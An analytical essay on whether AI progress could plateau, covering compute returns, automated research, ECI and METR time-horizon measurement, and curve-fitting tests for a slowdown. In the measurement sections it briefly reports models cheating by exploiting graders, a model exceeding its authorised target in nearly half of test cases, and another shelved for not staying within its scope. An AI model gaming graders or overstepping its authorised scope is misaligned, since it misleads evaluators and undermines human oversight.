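A model gets further with hard problems when it can work for longer, and on Ord's figures, letting it do so uses compute more efficiently than additional reinforcement learning. Much of the effect of reinforcement learning is to teach a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. In one early case Ord examined, most of the improvement came from chains about 30 times longer than before.

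Returns diminish here as well. A rise in score from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute averages 30 percentage points per factor of ten, and the gains must shrink as the score approaches 100%. Some combinations of model and test level off below 80%. A bigger difference from training is that the cost recurs with every answer, so reasoning chains 30 times longer make each answer about 30 times more expensive. Agents add to the cost because long tasks need many steps. Ord has also tracked how the cost of running models on METR's tasks changed as time horizons grew.

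Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on its rough estimate. At that rate, a task that needs 100 times more computation than a customer can afford would become affordable in two to three years. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, but it did so in eight months.

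Epoch points out that the estimate may be too generous. Developers often cut costs by training small models to imitate large ones, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in less predictable work. The estimate also applies only to a fixed level of capability. A customer who always wants the best available model, which defines the frontier, keeps paying for the longest running times. Longer running time could therefore keep the frontier moving while making the newest capabilities too expensive for most people for a year or two.

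### How one method succeeds another

If gains from each method eventually flatten, overall progress can continue only if another method takes over. In a passage quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes such a shift, in which developers mainly scaled pre-training from 2020 to 2023 and turned to reinforcement learning in 2024.

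A new method progresses quickly at first because it uses little compute. If it begins at 1% of training compute, a laboratory can expand it a hundredfold while only doubling the total. During that phase, capability can rise much faster than total compute. Afterwards, the compute spent on the method can grow only as fast as the total, as with older methods, and any diminishing returns begin to slow progress.

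For new methods to keep taking over from old ones, someone has to find the next method while the current one still gives large gains for little extra compute. The new method has to add capabilities that the old ones can't add with a similar amount of compute. It also has to work with existing models, as reinforcement learning did. A random network would almost never solve a hard mathematics problem, so there would be almost no successful attempts to reinforce, but a pre-trained model solves enough of them for training to start.

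The phase in which reinforcement learning produced gains with relatively little compute appears to have lasted about two years, from 2024 to some point in 2025 or 2026. Two successful methods are too few to show how often new ones arrive, and they don't guarantee a third. An older method can also start producing gains again. The perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 showed continued improvement in pre-training, which many people had written off after GPT-4.5.

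The leading candidates to follow reinforcement learning are running large groups of agents in parallel and using AI in AI research, though both have critics.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns at every step

In two guest posts on the economics blog Noahpinion in 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam made the most detailed case that these methods won't be enough to produce an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI systems build better ones ever faster. He still expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies. His argument is relevant to a stall because it covers every way compute might start to yield more capability than it does now.

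Naam compares different kinds of returns using power laws, in which output equals input raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 1, doubling the output takes twice the input. At 0.5 it takes four times as much, at 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse still, because every tenfold increase in input adds only the same amount of output. In the worst case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

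One of his examples comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply that experiments grow as token use raised to a power of just under 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. But researchers use tokens for many purposes besides starting experiments, and a laboratory can't run more experiments than its chips allow, however much help its staff get. The exponent therefore shouldn't be treated as a general law, but the example is a good reason not to measure progress in automation by token use.

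A thousand agents working in parallel can finish a thousand separate jobs about a thousand times faster than one agent, but they are much less useful for a single hard problem, because many will try the same ideas and get stuck in the same places. Naam reads the available experiments with larger teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much higher returns. In one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, and in another, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times faster.

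One case is awkward for this view. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. That is fair, since nobody has published what 100 agents would have managed in the same time, but it is hard to believe that a single agent would have produced the proof.

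Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts that friction will increase as laboratories add compute and agents, and that in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but each unit of progress had cost more than the last.

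None of this implies a stall while inputs are still growing. Pre-training has always had an exponent well below 0.2, yet the ECI has risen steadily because developers increased compute exponentially. But diminishing returns make progress more dependent on that growth. If budgets level off, a field with an exponent of 0.1 has very little else to sustain progress.

### Could automated research raise the yield?

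The strongest reply to Naam is that returns diminish for a fixed research effort, but that effort may grow. If better models do more of the research, laboratories will find better algorithms sooner, and each unit of compute will produce more capability. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the key quantity the returns to research. If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. When AI systems supply the research, returns above 1 allow the process to become self-sustaining.

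Cunningham and colleagues extend this into a loop in which more research effort leads to better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. Multiplying the strengths of these three links gives the strength of the loop. If the loop's strength is above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed constant. If it is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the effect dies out.

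They set the first link at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The second link is the gain of 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so the loop sustains itself only if each additional ECI point makes research more than about 15% more productive.

One comparison of two Anthropic models estimates how close the industry is to a 15% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If the earlier model had barely raised their productivity, the gain was about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

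Even a loop this weak, with a strength of about 0.56, has a large effect. If researchers improve algorithms by 10%, the resulting models eventually contribute another 5.6%, then about 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. Automated research could therefore more than double the gain from a discovery without causing explosive growth. But because the loop can't sustain itself, progress would still fade if the supplies of people, chips and data all stopped growing.

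Whether the loop can sustain itself depends heavily on uncertain inputs, and changing a single growth rate can change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which give only 2% to 4% per point in the same calculation. The loop would then need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself, close to Naam's own estimate of 5 to 10 times. However, a recent Epoch AI estimate puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for the loop to sustain itself.

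The loop also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's November assessment attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, although critics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* say the company's spending on compute has been growing even faster. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a system can become self-amplifying before its progress visibly speeds up.

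*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the money that AI earns, which pays for more research, and the improvements that AI could bring to other fields, such as chip design. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. Full automation is a demanding assumption. Without human intervention, OpenAI's models still failed to finish 14% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes.

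There are also reasons to expect a temporary acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by 45%. Making it free reduces the total by only another 5 percentage points, because the other process costs the same as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Anyone who extrapolated from the middle of a growth spurt would be disappointed when it ended, even though nothing had gone wrong.

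In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reports that two of the paper's authors find none of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence. Compute is the bottleneck that matters most for a stall. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs, with efficiency rising about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold in small models. In the extreme version of their model, better algorithms add nothing once there is too little training compute to make use of them. In that case, automated research would speed up progress while compute was growing, but could not keep capability rising for long after compute stopped growing.

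## How measurements can show a plateau that is not there, or miss one that is

Estimates of how much compute improves AI models mainly use two units, ECI points and hours of human work. Values in both units come from statistical models fitted to test results. An error that affects every AI model equally matters little, because it shifts the whole series up or down without changing its slope. Errors that change over time matter more, because they can make a rising trend look flat or a flat trend look like it is rising.

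### How the ECI turns test scores into one number

Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

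Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. The puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6, so its predicted ARC-AGI score is σ(0.21 × 4.6), or about 72%. Its predicted WeirdML score is only 59%. Conversely, a score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies an ECI of about 150.

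Nobody knows C, D or α beforehand, so Epoch estimates them together from a large, incomplete table of benchmark results. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still get comparable scores if other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. The current table has 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

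The slope also determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the frontier covers that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives models tasks, mostly in software and research, and records whether each attempt succeeds. It also has a time for each task, either measured on skilled people or estimated. It then fits this curve:

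P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. For a 16-hour task it is 23%. The same model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

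METR uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The two measures also share data, because METR's time horizons are one of the benchmarks in the ECI. If both bend in the same month, that is therefore weaker evidence than if they were independent.

Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, which is about 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author on the original study, writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because their results are correlated. Kwa argues that the study aimed to estimate a trend across several orders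 of magnitude, and that an error of this size in one model matters little for that purpose. However, it matters a great deal when judging whether progress has stopped in recent months.

The shortage of long tasks makes this worse for the most capable models. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model's horizon depended only on those five, each took exactly 16 hours, and β were still 0.6, two successes would give a horizon of 10 hours and three would give 26. The real fit also uses shorter tasks, so the swing is smaller, but once a model solves nearly all of those, its estimate depends mostly on the few long ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. A series of such lower bounds would look flat on a chart even if each model were much better than the last.

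Most of the longer tasks also lack human timings, so their lengths are estimated. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham for pointing out that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, if the estimates are too short, METR will understate progress when models reach those tasks.

### Saturated and faulty tests

Saturation is the most common cause of a false plateau. By Epoch's formula, increasing a model's ECI from 145 to 155 raises its ARC-AGI score from 48% to 88%. A ten-point increase from 163 to 173 raises the score only from 98% to just under 100%.

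Small errors also matter more near the top of a benchmark's scale. A rise from 50% to 52% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, but a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to more than 5, or over four months of progress at the recent rate. A few badly written questions can produce an error of two percentage points.

The ECI reduces this problem by relying on harder tests as models approach the maximum score on easy ones, but people have to keep making harder tests. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some saturate faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5, released about six months later, scored 88%.

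When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new test, the results lie on the flat bottom of the curve and give little information about the test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch also now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it gives a model an ECI. A model that scored above 90% on almost every test could therefore have no ECI until harder tests appeared, and the public record would not show its improvement until then.

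Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its easier tiers and 40% in the hardest, so a flawless mathematician would have scored only about 57% in the easier ones. Epoch rescales the old scores to allow for this, since a raw score of 54% in those tiers is 95% of the possible maximum. Before anyone had counted the errors, people could easily have mistaken a run of scores stuck at 57% for a limit on machine reasoning.

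Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, can make models look worse or better than they are. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. With about 82 such problems, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84% without cheating. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores without any gain in skill. Even when solutions by recent AI agents passed the tests, project maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

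### Cheating and training for the test

A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the software that grades it. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. Counting exploits as successes can hide a stall, because models may be improving only at exploiting the grader. Counting them as failures may understate a model's ability, since it might have managed the task without cheating.

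Changes in honesty between models would also distort the trend in scores. OpenAI describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test did not measure capability, but if a capability benchmark rewarded cheating, a similar change could make a better model score lower than its predecessor.

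Developers can also train for a test without breaking any rules. Kwa points out that any task a computer can grade can be used for reinforcement learning, so it is hard for METR to make tasks that don't overstate what models can do in real work. Such training can keep benchmark scores rising after general ability has stopped improving. When a new test replaces the old one, scores drop, and people may date the stall to the month the new test came out.

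An index of many benchmarks is harder to train for than a single benchmark, but specialisation can still distort it. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They take this as weak evidence of specialisation. If every laboratory specialised in code and most new benchmarks tested code, the ECI would keep rising even if all other abilities had stalled. METR's time horizons also vary by field, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

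### Harnesses and refusals

A model's test score can depend on its harness, the software that gives it the task, runs its tools and manages its memory. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, scored GPT-6 Astra twice on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Both results came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference does not show progress over time. If a series of scores mixed the two harnesses, a change of software could look like a breakthrough. Always using the standard harness would keep the series consistent, but could miss real improvements in how models work with their own tools.

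Safeguards cause a similar problem. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a prompt, its programming interface returns a refusal, and the evaluator can either retry with the older Claude Opus 4.8 or mark the task as failed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis used the older model's answers for about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index. If another evaluator ran the same tasks and counted those as failures, Fable 5 couldn't score above about 92%, however capable it was. Stricter safeguards in the next model could then cancel out a real capability gain in its score.

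### Why the scale matters

Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Steady gains on the index therefore appear as exponential growth in the time horizon. The next table uses this conversion for a hypothetical series of models whose ECI gains halve every year. The last column applies Epoch's formula for ARC-AGI.

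| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Predicted ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 4 hours | 72% |
| 1 | 160 | 16 hours | 96% |
| 2 | 165 | 32 hours | 98% |
| 3 | 167.5 | 45 hours | 99% |

The three measures show different trends for the same models. On the ECI, progress slows severely, from 10 points a year to 2.5. In hours, it looks roughly steady, with gains of 12, 16 and 13. The ARC-AGI column shows a plateau after the first year.

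Real models show the same effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, up from just under 5 for Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. Measured in hours, that gain was larger than all previous AI progress combined. On the ECI, the gain was 5 points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate.

Even the slowdown defined earlier, from 14 points a year to 6, would be easy to miss on a chart of the time horizon in hours, because the line would still curve upwards. Six points is 1.2 doublings, so a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 28 hours after one year and 63 after two.

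No theory of intelligence establishes which scale is the true one. Epoch says a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. That claim depends on the S-shaped curve in the index's formula, and a somewhat different curve could fit the scores about as well while putting the top models further apart. We can therefore be much more confident in the order of the models than in the distances between them. A complete stop would look flat on any of these scales, but for a slowdown, "plateau" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale, preferably before looking at the chart.

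### Models the public record leaves out

Public series include only models that outsiders can test and date them by release, so they may not reflect what laboratories have built or when. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the record rose only to 150.3 before Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in mid-November. The record was nearly flat for those three months, although the average pace was about 11 points a year.

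Restricted models leave larger gaps. Epoch AI's list of ECI record holders goes from GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to Claude Fable 5 in June, with no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. Anthropic scored it on an internal version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's account, explains that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that too few tests link it to the public index for the scores to be comparable. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. Independent evaluators couldn't test the later Claude Mythos 5 either, because Anthropic never released it publicly.

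Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have scored. A chart of public releases just has a gap in OpenAI's flagship series between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Withholding models usually makes public progress look slower than it is, but it can also hide a stall. Suppose a laboratory has six months' worth of unreleased improvements when its research stops producing new ones. It could keep setting public records for half a year by releasing them, and outsiders would see the stall only after they ran out.

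### What the Bayesian ECI does to error bars

Epoch AI's new method of November 2026 keeps the S-shaped curve but treats uncertainty differently. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues drew a model's error bar by changing its estimated capability until the overall fit became 5% worse. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but not the probability that the true value lies inside the bar.

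The new method is Bayesian. It starts with a very wide range of values for every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, and uses the scores to work out which combinations are plausible. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch reports the average of the plausible values as a model's ECI, with an interval that excludes the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. If the assumptions are right, the true value has a 90% chance of being in that interval.

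Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the new error bars as better justified and says that the new method allows direct comparisons between models. The error bars are not necessarily narrower than before, but direct comparisons are useful at the frontier, where intervals often overlap. If one model comes out ahead in 95% of the plausible combinations, it is probably better, even if the two intervals overlap so much that the models appear tied.

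The method also accounts for the fact that very high scores reveal little about a model's ability. By Epoch's formulas, a score of 99% on one benchmark gives an estimate of ability about five times less precise than a score of 50% does. A frontier model that scores near the maximum on most tests should therefore get a wide interval, and a flat stretch with such wide intervals is weak evidence of a plateau.

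Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error bars because their scores are fixed by convention to anchor the scale, not because anyone has measured them perfectly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. Fixing the anchors also makes distances beyond them less certain. The best score, 173, is 23 points above GPT-5, and that distance would be off by about a point if the estimated gap between the anchors were 5% too small or too large.

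The intervals leave out some possible errors. One number may not be enough to describe a model, the curve may have the wrong shape, and a developer may have trained for the tests. The change also creates a break in the series. Because Epoch fits all models together, even a model with no new results can get a different score when Epoch adds other data. Anyone looking for a plateau should use scores from a single fit and not join June's scores to November's.

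### Discoveries and the lag of open models

One alternative is to count things that people wanted done anyway. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up the rate of discovery. METR has also looked at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and sorted the improvements by whether humans or AI agents made them.

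Such records have no maximum score and no answer key for a model to memorise. They can also show the effects of restricted models to people who have no access to them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, a sign that AI was finding them at scale.

Discovery counts are hard to interpret because they depend on effort as well as ability. If ten times as many people start searching for vulnerabilities with the same model, the count will rise during a stall. The count will fall while models improve if the first searchers find all the easy vulnerabilities. Major mathematical results are so rare that a quarter without one is little evidence of a stall. Discovery counts are most useful as a check on benchmarks. If test scores rose for several years without a rise in discoveries, that would be a reason to doubt the tests.

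The lag of open models behind closed ones is another indicator. Developers of open models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. The table shows how long after a closed model some prominent open models reached the same level, based on Epoch's scores from before the Bayesian change.

| Open model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag | Distance from the record |
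|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month | 3.0 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months | 4.2 points |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months | 7.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months | 5.2 points |

If the frontier stalled, open models would probably keep improving for a while, since their developers would only have to repeat what others had already done. The distance in the last column would then shrink towards zero. If the frontier had stopped when Kimi K3 came out, open models gaining 14 points a year would have caught up in a little over four months. Faults that raise or lower all scores together affect this distance less, because subtracting one score from another largely cancels them.

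Some faults don't cancel out in the gap between open models and the record. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models train more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap look too small. The gap also looks too small because restricted closed models are missing from the record. A chip shortage could slow both groups and leave the gap unchanged during a real slowdown. Open models can also catch up by improving faster. Between April and July 2026 the gap fell from 7.7 to 5.2 points while the record rose by 4, so a narrowing gap is a sign of a stall only if the record has also stopped rising.

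## Statistical tests for a plateau, and how long they take

Nobody could recognise a stall on the day it began, even with faultless benchmarks, because record-setting models come out weeks or months apart and their scores scatter around any trend. A few weak releases look much the same whether or not progress has stopped. Detection delay is the time between a real change in trend and when the data can show it. A test that reacts to smaller shortfalls has a shorter delay but gives more false alarms.

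### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts the same way but later flattens towards a ceiling. The function σ(x) from the ECI formula is an S-curve with a ceiling of 1. Here x is time measured from the curve's midpoint, and the matching exponential is e^x. The S-curve is 10% below this exponential when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half.

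The table applies this to a time horizon that at first doubles every four months and has a ceiling of 64 hours.

| Months from midpoint | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | 4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| −12 | 8 hours | 7.1 hours |
| −8 | 16 hours | 12.8 hours |
| −4 | 32 hours | 21 hours |
| 0 | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| +4 | 128 hours | 43 hours |
| +8 | 256 hours | 51 hours |

The two curves stay within 20% of each other until eight months before the midpoint. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under 2 hours to over 20, so no test on such data could tell the curves apart before then. The early values also contain almost no information about the ceiling. If the ceiling were 640 hours instead of 64, the first entry in the last column would change from 3.8 hours to 4.0.

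The midpoint of the S-curve is also its inflection point, where the horizon grows fastest in hours. But in percentage terms, growth slows from the start, and at the midpoint the horizon takes twice as long to double as it did at first. Half of the total gain comes after the inflection point, so passing it doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged METR's finding that time horizons grow exponentially in a February 2026 preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would have an inflection point only far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own S-curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and got an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.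 If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the numbers implies, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in time rather than in the logarithm of time. If a curve is 20% too low for two models with horizons of one minute and 160 minutes, it misses by 0.2 and 32 minutes. The squared errors are 0.04 and 1,024, so the longer horizon counts 25,600 times as much. A tenfold error for GPT-3.5 (5 minutes instead of 30 seconds) adds no more to the total squared error than a 3% error at the 160-minute horizon. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

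METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the data, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues compared the two curves on an error that their S-curve was fitted to minimise and METR's exponential was not. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. But METR's choice isn't neutral either, because it gives GPT-2 as much weight as the newest model. A straight line through six years of logarithms can fit very well overall and still miss a bend in the last six months.

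The paper also offers a reason to expect a bend. It treats a model's time horizon as a product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from pre-training and other training without reasoning, and the second factor applies only to reasoning models. Each ability follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the model, that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last curve starts to flatten, and then levels off. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base ability was leveling off, so the two S-curves together looked like one exponential.

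A two-part model of base ability and reasoning, fitted to METR's data, places the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The later date is more than six months after the last language model in the data, so it depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning follows an S-curve at all. The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026.

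The paper's error figures for the two-part model show that such figures can't settle much. With S-curves for both abilities, the error is 204, much worse than the 27 for a single S-curve. With exponentials for both, it is 2,875. The exponential version includes METR's simple exponential, whose error is 340, as a special case (when γ₂ is zero), so its error could not have exceeded 340 if both fits had minimised the same error. It did because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks and then judged them by their errors in minutes.

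Ge and colleagues admit most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves minimise different errors, and they note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also say that nobody has validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract keeps the modest aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

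### What the next models did to the fit

An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Claude Opus 4.5, released more than five months after the supposed inflection, had a time horizon of under 5 hours, so the ceiling can hardly have been above 10 hours and was probably much lower. Claude Opus 4.6 came out four days before the preprint's date, and METR later put its horizon at about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April with a horizon of at least 16 hours. These results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because METR had enlarged its set of tasks, and the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours. Still, two models in a row above the ceiling count against the single S-curve.

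METR's exponential was also wrong, but its prediction was too low. With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late November would have grown to about 6 hours by early February, half of what METR measured then.

The two-part model is harder to check because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but the ECI allows a rough test. Under the model, reasoning ability can at most double after 6 June 2026 and base ability has little left to gain, so the time horizon should grow to a little over twice its June level and then stop. The best ECI score has risen by about ten points since June, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in the time horizon at five points per doubling. So far, this evidence is against the two-part model as well.

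The blogger Scott Alexander made fun of the paper in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He gave it first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of forecasts that growth in solar power was about to level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stop falling. In both cases, forecasters correctly believed that the trend had to end some day and kept predicting that it would end now. Alexander accepts that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. His objection is that this truism gives no information about the date, and that anyone who claims to know it should have a model of data centres, algorithms and the other causes of growth. (Without one, he would expect a trend to last about as long as it already has.)

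He is right about the single S-curve, but one of his examples supports the idea behind the two-part model. The air speed record rose through several generations of engines, each replacing one that had reached its limits. Then nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation, and the record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since. A series of S-curves can look like steady growth for decades and still end in a plateau. The failure of one fit in 2026 shows that its date was wrong, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will plateau in 2028 or 2030.

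### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to earlier data and test how well they predict later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and used them to predict the results of models released in the next six months. It then added one more model to the early part and repeated the process until the data ran out. This procedure, called expanding-window validation, scores curves only on their predictions, so matching every fluctuation in the earlier data does not in itself improve a curve's score.

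Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the test couldn't establish a precise growth rate. It also couldn't separate the effect of reasoning itself from the effects of heavier reinforcement learning and longer running times, which arrived in the same months.

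WeirdML was the only measure for which a single straight line predicted best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models much for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

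Epoch's choice of curves matters more to the question of a stall than its result does. It included a straight line, five curves that it constrained to bend only upwards, and two broken lines, which were the only candidates whose slope could fall. None could flatten gradually towards a ceiling, as the S-curve of Ge and colleagues does. Each broken line also has only one break, which would fall at the acceleration of 2024, so a later slowdown would only have made the second part of the line a little less steep.

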